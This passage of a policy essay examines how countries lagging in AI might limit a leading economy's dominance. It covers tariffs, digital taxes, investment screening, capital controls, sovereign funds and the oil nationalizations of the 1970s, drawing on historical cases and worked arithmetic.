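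Between 1803 and 1815, the better-protected regions added more mechanized spinning capacity than the others. They still had more of the industry long afterwards, and their lead in industrial value added per person lasted until the second half of the nineteenth century. Juhász also compared countries in an earlier version of the work, and found that in 1850 France and Belgium, both formerly part of the Empire, still had larger cotton-spinning industries than the continental countries that the blockade had not sheltered.

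France continued to keep most British cotton goods out by law for decades after the peace, so the survival of French spinning doesn't prove that it could compete. Exports are a better test, because French tariffs could not help French firms abroad. In a summary reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, Juhász reports that French cotton exports rose substantially after the peace, and that firms in regions with more spinning capacity at the end of the war were more productive 30 years later. But comparing regions doesn't show whether the Empire as a whole gained, because some of the growth in the north may have come at the expense of the south, and French buyers paid more for yarn throughout.

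Juhász warned against applying the result too freely. In an article by the American Economic Association (2017), she said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". A laggard in AI meets that condition by definition. But she also pointed out that multinational companies now move technology and people easily between countries, so a country may be able to catch up without protection. This second warning applies fully to AI if American companies build laboratories and train engineers in Germany. If they keep their best methods at home, the laggards are closer to the position of France, which had to learn from Britain despite a British ban on exporting textile machinery.

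The blockade kept out British yarn, but France could copy spinning machines because their principle was already well known on the continent. A laggard that shut out American AI services would need another source of know-how, such as open-weight models and published research. It would also need chips, just as French mills needed raw cotton from overseas.

Evidence from the late nineteenth century is weaker because it compares whole countries. The economic historian Kevin O'Rourke found that among ten countries between 1875 and 1914, those with higher tariffs tended to grow faster. Douglas Irwin replied that the pattern owed much to countries such as Canada and Argentina, which charged high tariffs mainly to raise revenue and grew by exporting farm products with the help of foreign capital. Sibylle Lehmann and O'Rourke later found that the link with growth held for tariffs on manufactured goods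 but not for those on food, which fits the infant-industry argument better than the original finding did. But these comparisons can't rule out that governments were more willing to protect industries they already expected to grow.

Brazil's computer policy resembles the AI case more closely. From the late 1970s the Brazilian government reserved the market for small computers for Brazilian-owned firms, and by the late 1980s it had banned nearly all imports of them. In *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) assessed the protected firms using hedonic methods, which estimate how much each feature, such as memory or speed, adds to a computer's price. This let them track the price of the same amount of computing over time. Comparing sticker prices would have been misleading because a computer sold in 1990 was much better than one sold in 1982.

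On this measure the Brazilian firms improved rapidly, but foreign firms improved faster. The best combination of price and performance available in Brazil had been available abroad three to five years earlier. Luzio and Greenstein estimate that the loss to Brazilian buyers was close to 20% of the country's spending on microcomputers. The strong protection lasted until Fernando Collor became president in 1990.

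Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* is more favourable, and credits the Brazilian state with building up domestic technical ability and limiting the market influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade. The two accounts are compatible, because whether the policy succeeded depends on its aim. It kept the American company IBM from dominating Brazilian computing for a time, but after more than ten years it had not produced an industry that could match that of the United States.

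French spinning probably did better than Brazilian computing partly because the leader's technology was improving more slowly. A French spinner who mastered a British machine could use it profitably for many years, whereas a Brazilian firm that had copied one personal computer found that foreign firms were already selling the next. AI is more like computers in this respect, so a lag of the same length could cost far more than it did in spinning. If the price of a given AI capability halves every year, a country three years behind the leader pays eight times as much for it, and a country five years behind pays 32 times as much.

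Chinese AI companies are seven months behind the leader, much closer than Brazilian computer makers ever were, and they have a home market of more than a billion people. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) reports the view of opponents of digital tariffs that such tariffs could work only for the few economies with domestic or regional markets large enough to sustain protected firms. A protected Norwegian AI company would have too few customers to pay for training a competitive model. A company protected by the EU, or by a group of countries acting together, might have enough.

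Poorer governments can answer this criticism by saying that they can't afford the alternatives. Rich countries can support an industry with subsidies and government contracts, but a government with little money may have only tariffs, which raise revenue instead of using it up.

### Why customs duties miss online services

A customs officer can stop a container, check its contents and charge the importer a percentage of their value, but these steps work poorly when a Brazilian law firm sends a contract to an AI system in Texas and receives a summary. As Jose explains, the customs authority would have to identify the dutiable product, set its value, decide when the import took place, establish where it came from and collect the duty. Value is hard to set if the law firm pays a flat monthly fee for thousands of summaries, and origin is hard to establish if the AI company answers from a data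 centre in a third country. If the law firm instead downloads an open-weight model for free, a percentage duty on its price is zero.

Indonesia is the only member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) known to have put software and other digital goods into its customs schedule. It did so in 2018 and set the duty at zero. It has since promised the United States that it will remove the entry.

Until this year, governments also had a diplomatic reason not to impose tariffs on digital imports. In 1998 the WTO's members declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", and they kept renewing this moratorium for 28 years, apart from two temporary lapses. It was a political promise that no member could enforce through the WTO's dispute system, and the members never agreed on what it covered. India, Indonesia and South Africa argued that it covered only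 the signal, so a government could still tax the film or software the signal carried. Most rich countries, and several developing ones, thought it covered the content as well, since almost all the value is in the content.

The moratorium expired in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, could not agree on how long to extend it. The United States wanted almost five years, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two. Türkiye later dropped its opposition to a temporary extension, and EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026) says the EU wants to restore the moratorium for all members. But the WTO's General Council met again on 5 and 6 October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

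Smaller groups have made replacement promises, with different consequences for a laggard:

- **The pledge of May 2026.** The United States and 18 other members, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Argentina, promised not to charge duties on one another's electronic transmissions, as The Nation Thailand reported at the time. The group had grown to 23 by the end of the month. These countries have given up the option of a customs duty on American AI, at least for as long as they keep the pledge.
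- **The Agreement on Electronic Commerce.** A group of 67 members, 40% of the WTO, agreed to bring a permanent ban on such duties into force among themselves. The United States is not one of them, so the agreement does not protect American exports.

Both promises cover content as well as the signal, and that content would include an AI system's answers. The larger agreement's legal standing is disputed because the WTO needs consensus to add it to its rules and some members refuse. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States declared at a July meeting that the deal was not a WTO agreement. In October, according to Trade β Blog, the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the ratification documents, and the EU defended her right to do so.

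Brazil and India have joined neither group, so no promise to the WTO's whole membership now prevents them from taxing American AI at the border. Other countries may have bound themselves in separate trade agreements. The lapse probably matters less than it appears to. Jose thinks practical difficulties did more than the moratorium to prevent such duties, and those difficulties remain. A region may solve them more easily than a single country could. For example, the digital protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area promises duty-free treatment to digital products that originate in member states. To apply it, African governments will need rules to decide where a digital product comes from, and they would need the same rules to charge a duty on products from outside.

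### How a digital services tax works

A government collects a digital services tax directly from the company rather than at the border. France's tax, introduced in 2019, took 3% of revenue from targeted advertising and online marketplaces. It applied only to groups with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France, which exempted nearly all French firms. The tax office calculates the French revenue by multiplying a service's worldwide revenue by the share of its users who are in France. If a company earns €10 billion worldwide from targeted advertising and 8% of its users are in France, the taxable revenue is €800 million and the tax is €24 million.

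A company can't reduce a digital levy by moving its profits to Ireland, because the levy is charged on revenue. This also makes the burden uneven. At 3% of revenue, a company with a profit margin of 30% gives up a tenth of its profit, one with a margin of 5% gives up more than half, and one that is losing money still has to pay. AI companies that spend heavily on chips and research could be in any of these positions.

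Existing taxes would reach little of the leader's income from AI, since lawmakers designed them for search engines, social networks and marketplaces. When a German manufacturer pays an American company to run its factory, the payment is neither advertising revenue nor a commission on a sale between users. A laggard would have to extend the tax to AI fees and raise the rate a great deal. In the single-seller example above, a tax at the French rate of 3% takes 0.75 out of a profit of 25. The tax that limited foreign ownership in Wossnig's simulation was 30%.

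User counts are also a poor guide to where an AI company's revenue comes from. A factory might pay millions for a system that only three employees use, while a million students use a free version of the same model. A tax on AI would work better if it were based on customers' payments, which their own accounts record. Germany, for example, could require its firms to withhold the tax from payments to foreign suppliers, as many countries already do with royalties.

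Critics of digital tariffs recommend ordinary consumption taxes instead, because these raise money more efficiently and treat foreign and domestic sellers alike. But a value-added tax would do little to limit a leader's income from sales to businesses, which can normally reclaim the tax they pay on inputs. It also would not protect domestic AI firms, since they would be taxed in the same way as foreign ones.

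Governments that prefer to divide taxes on large technology companies by agreement have made little progress. OECD talks on giving more taxing rights to the countries where users live have stalled, and Jose notes that the United States has both threatened and imposed trade measures in response to national digital taxes. Some observers conclude that developing countries should not permanently give up customs duties on digital products, even though these duties are awkward, while their other ways of taxing the same income are under pressure.

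### The American proposal to bar Chinese models

The most detailed current plan for an import ban on AI comes from the United States, which is ahead of China, the country it wants to keep out. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce 'No Adversarial AI Act'* describes an earlier bipartisan bill that would have kept them out of federal agencies.

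The chairmen cite telecommunications equipment as a precedent. In 2012 a House committee warned that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects AI models to be harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the product's buyers may never learn where the model came from. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

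The ban would do very little to limit China's income. An American company that runs a free model on American servers pays the Chinese developer nothing, so if it has to stop, the developer loses nothing and the company bears the whole cost of a more expensive replacement. The economic argument for the ban therefore depends on future payments. The chairmen contend that Chinese developers, with state support, are accepting heavy losses now to make foreign customers dependent and charge them later. The recent licence changes are consistent with that account, but also with an ordinary business that gives a product away to become known and then looks for revenue. The chairmen's other argument is about security, and it would hold even if the models stayed free.

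American developers would gain some protection, but only where the government is the customer or the regulator. The chairmen seem to accept that this would not be enough. They also want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power, and to direct its own agencies to use the resulting models. The investigation examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). A ban without a good domestic substitute would make companies pay more, much as Brazil's computer buyers did.

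None of this is law yet, and the Trump administration is considering a milder measure. According to The Jerusalem Post, it may require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, which would discourage the practice without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Enforcing a ban would require the same information, so the chairmen also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, a supplier might unknowingly sell a federal agency a product that contains a Chinese model.

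## Limiting foreign ownership: investment screening and capital controls

Even if Germany kept American AI out of its market, an American company could buy its German competitors. If Germany let the AI in, the company could spend its German earnings on German shares, as the foreign owner does in Wossnig's simulation. A laggard's government can try to prevent these purchases through investment screening or capital controls.

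### How a review works

American officials have screened foreign purchases since 1975 through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 explains that most buyers file voluntarily because the government will not normally reopen a deal that the committee has cleared. Filing is compulsory for some investments in companies that make critical technologies, and for some purchases by buyers in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. The committee has 45 days to review a full notice and can take another 45 to investigate. If it finds a risk that it can't resolve, the president has 15 days to prohibit the purchase or order the buyer to sell. The committee can also open a case on a deal that nobody filed, even after the sale.

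Officials often prefer conditions to a ban. A buyer may have to keep certain technology in the United States, run separate computer networks, accept a director the government has approved, or guarantee supplies to the government for some years. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. Five months later the Trump administration allowed the purchase, after Nippon Steel signed a security agreement and gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some decisions.

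Britain requires buyers to notify the government of purchases in 17 areas of the economy, including AI. It then has 30 working days to clear a deal or call it in for closer review.

In the EU, national governments screen foreign investment. When the first EU rules came into force in April 2019, 14 member states had no screening at all, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, and a buyer could enter the single market through one of them. All 27 now have a screening law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to screen purchases in a common list of sensitive fields. It will also cover purchases that a foreign company makes through a subsidiary inside the EU, which the old rules did not. If a buyer fails to notify a deal, governments will be able to call it in for review for at least 15 months afterwards, and in some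 countries for five years, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI screening in Ireland* (2026). The new rules apply from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), which is a long wait if AI advances as fast as peaceful domination would require. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026), A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain even then.

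The EU's common list includes AI (Agence Europe, *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*, 2026). Mondaq, writing before the final text, described a narrow category of general-purpose AI that matters for space or defence. Britain plans to narrow its own list by dropping "off-the-shelf" AI from compulsory notification and concentrating on firms that develop or modify advanced AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Both choices make sense if the worry is espionage, but they would do little about an American purchase of a haulage company or a chain of clinics that had replaced its staff with rented AI. In an automated economy, such companies might own much of the capital.

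None of these laws sets a ceiling on foreign ownership. CFIUS considers only national security, though it may take into account that a buyer has made several purchases in one industry. In the EU, a government that restricts the movement of capital must point to a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The EU lists the "weaponisation of economic dependencies" as a risk, so a government might argue that American owners already hold so much of its economy that one more purchase would be dangerous. A court would then have to decide whether an owner can be a serious threat without having threatened anyone.

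### How many purchases governments stop

The latest official counts show that governments stop very few of the purchases they review.

| Authority and period | Cases | Stopped | Allowed with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 347 filings | 9 | 15 |
| EU governments, 2025 | 4,773 cases | About 1% prohibited, 3% withdrawn | 9% |
| Britain, April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,324 notifications | 1 | 8 |

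The EU percentages cover only cases that governments formally screened, and come from *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, a summary of European Commission figures by the law firm Gide. The American total of nine consists of two purchases that the president prohibited and seven that the parties abandoned, either because CFIUS saw no way to remove the risk or because the parties rejected its terms. Clifford Chance (2026) notes that more deals failed in this way than the year before, possibly because more of the filings were sensitive. There were more American filings than deals because buyers withdrew and refiled 37 notices within the year.

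These figures leave out buyers who never made an offer because they expected a refusal. Serdar Dinc and Isil Erel studied large takeover bids in the EU between 1997 and 2006. When a government opposed a foreign bid, the bid was more likely to fail, and foreign companies were less likely to bid for other firms in that country later. In the United States, David Godsell, Ugur Lel and Darius Miller found that foreign takeovers in security-sensitive industries fell after Congress tightened screening in 2007. So screening reduces takeovers by more than the official counts suggest, but neither study shows a fall in foreign ownership of a whole economy.

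Refusing acquisitions at today's rates would do little to limit an AI leader's purchases. American investors made 716 acquisitions in the EU in 2025, or 30% of all foreign acquisitions there, according to Gide. If governments had prohibited 1% of them, Americans would still have bought 709 companies. France uses its powers more actively and attached conditions to 49% of the authorisations within its regime's scope in 2025. But a condition such as keeping the acquired company's research laboratory in Grenoble doesn't stop the profits from going to California.

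European governments would also have to change which buyers they target. Of the nine British deals that ended in a ban or conditions, three involved buyers associated with China, the highest number for any foreign country. To limit an American AI leader's ownership, they would need to refuse companies from an ally that is also the EU's largest source of foreign investment.

### Ways round a review

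Screening laws focus on control, but the leader's income share depends on who receives the profits. Suppose a German company earns 10 a year. An American investor who buys all of it collects 10 and will probably have to notify the authorities if the company is in a sensitive field. An investor who buys 5% of each of twenty such companies also collects 10 but controls none of them. The new EU rules exclude purchases of shares "intended purely for financial investment", so an American pension fund could make the second investment without a review. If millions of American savers did the same through index funds, they could own a large part of German industry without any authority having reviewed the purchases.

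A company can also acquire a firm's technology without buying the firm. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, which remained a separate company, and paid to license its models, for a reported $650 million in total. Both firms were American, but a company from the leader could do the same to a laggard's best laboratory. Britain's competition authority later decided that it could treat the arrangement as a merger, although it allowed the deal to stand. A government can therefore write a screening law that covers mass hiring, but it is harder to stop engineers from accepting better jobs one by one. Britain had already lost control of its most important AI laboratory through an ordinary acquisition when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, eight years before the present screening law took effect.

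A leader can avoid takeover reviews by building new facilities instead of buying local companies. American companies announced 699 new plants, offices and similar projects in the EU in 2025, 38% of the foreign total, according to Gide. Some of these projects could be the assets that matter most in an AI economy, such as data centres. The French treasury has clarified that data centres which only rent out space for other companies' machines should in principle fall outside its screening regime.

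To cap foreign ownership, a government would need a rule limiting how much foreigners may own, however they acquire it. Several governments adopted such rules when the United States dominated the leading industries of the time.

### Countries that tried to limit American ownership

In *The American Challenge* (1967), the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber warned that in 15 years American industry in Europe might be the world's third industrial power, after the United States and the Soviet Union. He reported that American companies made about 80% of Europe's computers and 95% of its integrated circuits, then the newest electronic technology. By his figures, they financed roughly nine tenths of their European investments with money borrowed, earned or received as subsidies in Europe. A tax on dollars entering France would have missed most of this investment.

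In early 1964 the French government turned down a bid by the American company General Electric for Machines Bull, France's main computer maker. But no French group could finance a rescue that worked, and General Electric took control later that year. American manufacturers that met resistance in France could also build factories in Belgium or West Germany and sell to French customers without paying a tariff. Servan-Schreiber opposed shutting the Americans out. He wanted European governments to pay for research and education and to let companies merge across borders until they were large enough to compete.

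American ownership in Europe kept growing, but it didn't lead to domination. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person in Western Europe rose from about half of the American level in 1950 to roughly 70% in 1973, while the American share of world output fell from 27% to 22%. European workers learned to use American methods, and most of the value they produced stayed in Europe as wages. The domination Servan-Schreiber forecast would be a greater danger in an economy where machines did the work, because the owners would receive most of the income.

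From 1950, Japan required foreign companies to get official approval before investing there or licensing technology to a Japanese firm in return for foreign currency. The trade ministry used this power to bargain. In 1960 it let IBM manufacture in Japan only after IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors for a royalty of no more than 5%. When Texas Instruments applied to build a chip factory, the ministry made it wait four years, share the factory with Sony and license its patents. Japan began to relax these limits in 1967, but foreign companies never became important owners. In 1990 foreign direct investment, meaning controlling or other lasting stakes, amounted to about 0.3% of Japan's GDP. The economy grew by more than 9% a year between 1950 and 1973.

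India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 was equally effective at limiting ownership. It required most foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian businesses to 40%, with exceptions for exporters and firms with advanced technology. Many sold shares to Indian investors and stayed. IBM refused to share ownership and left in 1978, and a state company took over maintaining its machines. With less foreign competition, Indian firms such as HCL began making small computers. By 1990 foreign direct investment was only about 0.5% of India's GDP, but the economy had grown by about 3% a year in the 1970s, a third of post-war Japan's rate. India liberalised in 1991, and IBM returned the following year in a joint venture with Tata, an Indian conglomerate.

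Japan and India both kept foreign ownership below 1% of GDP, but Japan grew three times as fast. The ownership limits can't explain that difference. Japanese firms bought foreign technology on a large scale, invested about a third of national output and had to compete in export markets. Most Indian firms needed licences to expand, had little access to foreign technology and sold to a protected home market. Japan's experience shows that a country can catch up quickly while keeping out foreign owners, if it can get the technology another way. IBM licensed its patents because it wanted to sell in Japan. An AI leader that expected its customers to become rivals, as Kokotajlo suggests it would, might give up the market instead. The laggard would then depend on other suppliers or open-weight models.

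Canada reviewed foreign takeovers case by case. Around 1970, foreign companies, most of them American, controlled more than half of Canadian manufacturing. The Foreign Investment Review Agency, which Parliament created in 1973, approved a takeover only if it brought "significant benefit to Canada". The agency approved about nine in ten of the applications it decided, often after the buyer had promised to create jobs or buy Canadian supplies. The United States complained, and in 1984 a trade panel ruled that the promises to buy Canadian broke international rules. The next year, a new government replaced the agency with one more welcoming to foreign investors.

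Foreign companies' share of Canada's non-financial corporate assets fell from over a third in the early 1970s to about a quarter by the mid-1980s. Much of the fall came from the government and Canadian companies buying foreign-owned oil and mining firms, so the agency accounts for only part of it. Canadian growth slowed after 1973, as it did in nearly every rich country. Of these cases, Canada's law is the most similar to present-day screening, and it probably did the least to change who owned the economy.

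### Limits on money coming in

Capital controls can go further than screening by taxing or forbidding foreign purchases of shares, land and companies, including the small stakes that screening leaves out. Suppose the United States is the AI leader and its companies earn €10 billion a year in AI fees from Germany. They can spend the euros on German goods or German assets, or sell them to someone who then has the same choice. If the German government closes its asset markets to foreigners, the euros can be spent only on German goods or on foreign assets that Germans already own. Germany would then pay for its AI mainly with exports instead of shares in its companies. The euro would probably have to fall for foreigners to buy enough German exports, and a weaker euro would make American AI more expensive for Germans.

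Governments have rarely used capital controls for this purpose. They have mostly used them to prevent financial crises in which foreign lenders pour money into a country and then suddenly take it out. Chile, the standard example, generally required foreign investors from 1992 to 1998 to deposit 30% of many kinds of inflow with the central bank for a year without interest. If interest rates are 6%, an investor who brings in 100 loses 1.8 in interest on the deposit of 30, or about 2.6% of the 70 left to invest. That may deter someone who plans to stay for one year, but it costs someone who stays for ten only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

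Studies of Chile mostly found that, as this arithmetic suggests, foreigners lent for longer but the total amount of money coming in hardly changed. Nicolás Magud, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reviewed more than 30 studies of many countries and similarly found that controls on inflows shifted them towards longer maturities and gave central banks more freedom to set interest rates, but didn't seem to reduce the net volume.

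Capital controls that favour long-term investors help a finance minister worried about a crisis, because those investors can't leave overnight. They are not much use to a government worried about domination, since they also favour an American company that buys a factory to keep for 30 years. The evidence doesn't rule out that a tougher policy could work. Chile only charged investors a small fee, while Japan and India kept foreign ownership low for decades by refusing investors entry or limiting what they could own.

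Investors can also get around partial controls. In October 2009 Brazil imposed a 2% tax on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, and a year later raised it to 6% for bonds. Investors turned to derivatives, contracts whose value follows that of an asset, which let them bet on Brazilian interest rates without buying the bonds. In 2011 the government taxed some derivatives too. Elsewhere, companies have relabelled short-term loans as direct investment because officials restrict it less.

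The economist Michael Klein distinguishes "walls", which are broad and permanent capital controls, from "gates", which governments open and close as needed. He found little evidence that gates achieved their aims. A country that already has a wall has staff who know how investors evade controls, and its investors have fewer foreign accounts through which to move money. A laggard that waited until the leader was pulling ahead would have to impose broad controls quickly and without these advantages.

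Border controls are also weak against an AI supplier that already operates in the country. If an American company earns its fees through a German subsidiary and uses them to buy German shares, the purchase moves no money across the border. American firms financed most of their European expansion this way in Servan-Schreiber's day. To stop such purchases, a government has to restrict buyers according to who owns them, as India did and as the new EU screening rules do for sensitive sectors.

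### Keeping savings at home

A government can also restrict money leaving the country. Under full automation, investors would want to put their savings wherever machines earned the most, which might be the leader's territory. If German savers sent their money to Texas, German companies would have less to spend on robots and Germany's share of world output would fall. Trammell warns that a country that outgrew the rest of the world in this way might be able to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

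The evidence that controls reduce outflows is somewhat better than the evidence that they reduce inflows. Mahir Binici, Michael Hutchison and Martin Schindler compared 74 countries between 1995 and 2005 and found that controls could substantially reduce outflows, though only rich countries seemed able to enforce them. Malaysia is the best-known exception. It stopped foreigners from taking money out for a year during the Asian financial crisis of 1998 and then recovered, but neighbours without such a ban recovered too.

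China's experience shows how much money can leave a country despite capital controls. Chinese citizens may normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Yet between mid-2014 and early 2017 the central bank spent about a quarter of its $4 trillion in reserves, largely to support the currency while companies and households moved money abroad. The government slowed the outflow only by enforcing its rules much more strictly. One common way to evade controls is false invoicing. An importer pays a friendly foreign supplier 120 for goods worth 100, and the supplier puts the other 20 into the importer's foreign account. Customs officers can check an invoice for steel or shoes against the market price, but an AI service may not have one. A German subsidiary could send profits to its American parent by paying it a higher licence fee.

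### Buying a stake in the leader

Stopping savers from investing abroad also stops them from sharing in the leader's growth. In a June 2026 interview with Patel and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell advised countries such as India and Nigeria to "prioritize trying to index", meaning to buy a broad selection of the companies that will gain from AI. A state-owned investment fund could do this, or the government could subsidise citizens to buy shares. Trammell would not rely on shares alone, because retraining workers would be useful if AI advanced slowly. But poor countries have little invested in these companies, so he thinks they should start buying now.

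The two policies affect the leader's output share and income share in opposite ways. In the earlier example, the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and collects another 5 in profits from abroad. Suppose the other countries also have 4 units to invest, which would earn 10% a year at home or 30% in the leader's economy, and that each return appears as extra output where the money is invested.

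| What happens to the 4 | Other countries' income | Leader's output share | Leader's income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 35.4 | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Goes to the leader | 36.2 | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Goes to the leader, which then keeps the returns | 35.0 | 60.5% | 65.4% |

Investing in the leader makes the laggards richer and reduces the leader's share of world income, but it also helps the leader produce more. A government that fears dependence on foreign production might keep its country's savings at home, while one that cares about its citizens' incomes would invest in the leader. The outcome in the last row is the worst for the laggards, because they have financed some of the leader's growth and get nothing from it.

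After ten years, 100 invested abroad at 30% grows to 1,379, compared with 259 at home at 10%. If the government cared only about the average result, the foreign investment would be better unless the chance of losing everything exceeded about 15% a year. With slower growth, a much smaller risk would make the home investment better. If the leader's assets earn 8% and domestic ones 5%, a 3% annual risk of losing everything is enough.

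These estimated returns may be too high even if the leader grows by 30% a year. When investors expect fast growth, they pay more for shares today and earn less on them afterwards. Trammell's argument still partly holds, because very productive machines would push up interest rates generally, so even a careful saver could earn a high return. A gap in returns between the two countries also tends to close as money moves to the one with higher returns, unless controls or practical delays hold the money back.

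Choosing the right companies is also difficult. Patel pointed out that a few firms now produce most of the gains and that some are private, so a fund that held only the S&P 500 could miss them. According to Trammell, the share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell still considers indexing fairly easy, since most of the market remains public, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. Anthropic has since filed to do so. A large state fund can also buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't.

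Imas thought much depended on whether AI turned out more like electricity or social media. Most of the value of electric power went to the factories and households that used it, whereas social media companies kept much more of the gain. If open models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, AI may resemble electricity, and a fund could hold almost any broad set of companies. If a single American firm pulls far ahead, the fund would need shares in that firm, which may be expensive or unavailable.

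Shares have one advantage over taxes. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) receives dividends and can vote its shares wherever a company moves. If an American company closes its automated factory in Germany and builds the next one in Morocco, a German fund that owns shares in the company still receives dividends even though the German government loses the tax from the factory.

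European investors already held €2.79 trillion of direct investment in the United States at the end of 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investors pull €220b from global markets as foreign investment dwindles* (2026). Most of this is in subsidiaries and large stakes in particular companies, so it may include few of the assets that would grow fastest with AI. Nigeria or Bangladesh would start with far smaller US holdings.

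A government can hold a national stake abroad while limiting how much money its own citizens can send there. For years, China restricted what households could send abroad while its central bank accumulated trillions of dollars in foreign assets. Combining the two lets officials decide how much of the country's savings to risk in the leader's economy. They still face the choice in the table, because money invested in American shares can't also buy German robots.

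The leader would decide whether a foreign fund could invest in its companies. A fund controlled by a foreign government may have to notify CFIUS before it takes a substantial interest in an American company with critical technology. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, home to several large state funds, were involved in 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, more than investors from any other country except China and Japan. Small, passive stakes usually escape review, so a laggard could still collect dividends but would have almost no influence over the companies.

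Once the fund has bought its shares, the leader could freeze them. In 2022 the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Few laggards would give the leader such strong grounds, but it might also freeze shares in response to a tax or a seized factory. A freeze would also come during a dispute, when the laggard most needed the money, so averages over many years understate the danger. Holding the shares through a bank in Switzerland or Singapore might protect the fund from a court order in New York, but it wouldn't stop the leader's government from forbidding its companies to pay the fund dividends.

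## Taking foreign assets: the oil nationalizations of the 1970s

Governments can also take what foreigners already own. They did so on the largest scale in the oil industry of the 1970s, when countries with weak armies and few engineers took over most of the oil that American, British, French and Dutch companies produced abroad. The companies came from some of the richest countries, so the episode is probably the best historical test of whether expropriation can hold back a dominant economy.

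### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in 1971 why such companies are vulnerable. Before a company drills, nobody knows how much oil there is, and the company can still take its money and engineers to another country, so a government that wants the investment has to offer low taxes. Once the company has found oil and paid for wells, pipelines and a port, it can't take them away, and the risk that justified the low taxes is gone. Local staff also learn how to run the field. The government can then demand far better terms. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*.

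The original oil agreements in the Middle East left host governments a lot to renegotiate. According to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981), the companies alone decided how much Persian Gulf oil to produce and at what price, while the host government only set the tax, sometimes at a level the companies had largely chosen.

In 2006 the Russian government pressed Shell in the way Vernon described. Shell had sunk billions into a gas project off Sakhalin, and oil prices were climbing. A state environmental agency threatened to withdraw the project's licence, and Shell agreed to cut its share from 55% to 27.5%. The state gas company Gazprom took control for $7.5 billion. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) describes that price as far below market value.

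Vernon's idea fits oil and mining better than manufacturing. A carmaker can withhold its next model from a government that raises its taxes, but a government can run a finished oil well with much less help from its owner. Later case studies found many companies that kept their bargaining power for decades because the host country still needed something from them.

### When seizure pays

A government deciding whether to seize an asset can compare what it would earn as owner with what it already earns in tax. Seizure pays if

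N − P > T

N is the value of running the asset alone, P is the total cost of the penalties that follow, and T is the value of continuing to tax the foreign owner.

Suppose an oil field earns 100 a year under a foreign company, which pays 60 of that in tax. A state company would run the field less well and earn 80. If the government discounts the future at 10% a year, a payment of 1 every year, starting now, is worth 11 today (1 for this year and 10 for all later years). The field is then worth 880 to the government if it owns the field and 660 if it only taxes it, so the government gains from seizing the field as long as the penalties cost it less than 220.

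Those penalties include compensation, a boycott of the oil, sanctions by the owner's government, and the loss of investment from other foreigners. The company's 40 a year is worth 440, twice what the government gains by taking the field. A government that paid full compensation would lose 220, because it would be buying a field that it runs worse than the seller did.

The result also depends on how far ahead the government looks. If the state company earns 80 for five years and then only 50, because it has neglected exploration, the field is worth 675 under state ownership, barely more than the 660 from tax. But a president who cares only about the next five years compares 334 from state ownership with 250 from tax, and may seize the field anyway.

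A temporary rise in the oil price makes seizure more attractive. If the price doubles for one year, the state company earns 160 in that year and the field is worth 960. Under a contract that fixes the tax at 60, the gain from seizure rises from 220 to 300. If the tax doubles along with the price, the gain rises only to 240.

### How the companies lost their oil

By 1970, governments faced smaller penalties for seizing oil. After Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938 and Iran in 1951, the companies kept both countries' oil out of most foreign markets, which discouraged other governments from nationalizing theirs. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin argued in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* that events in North Africa in 1971 showed these governments that the companies' sanctions no longer worked.

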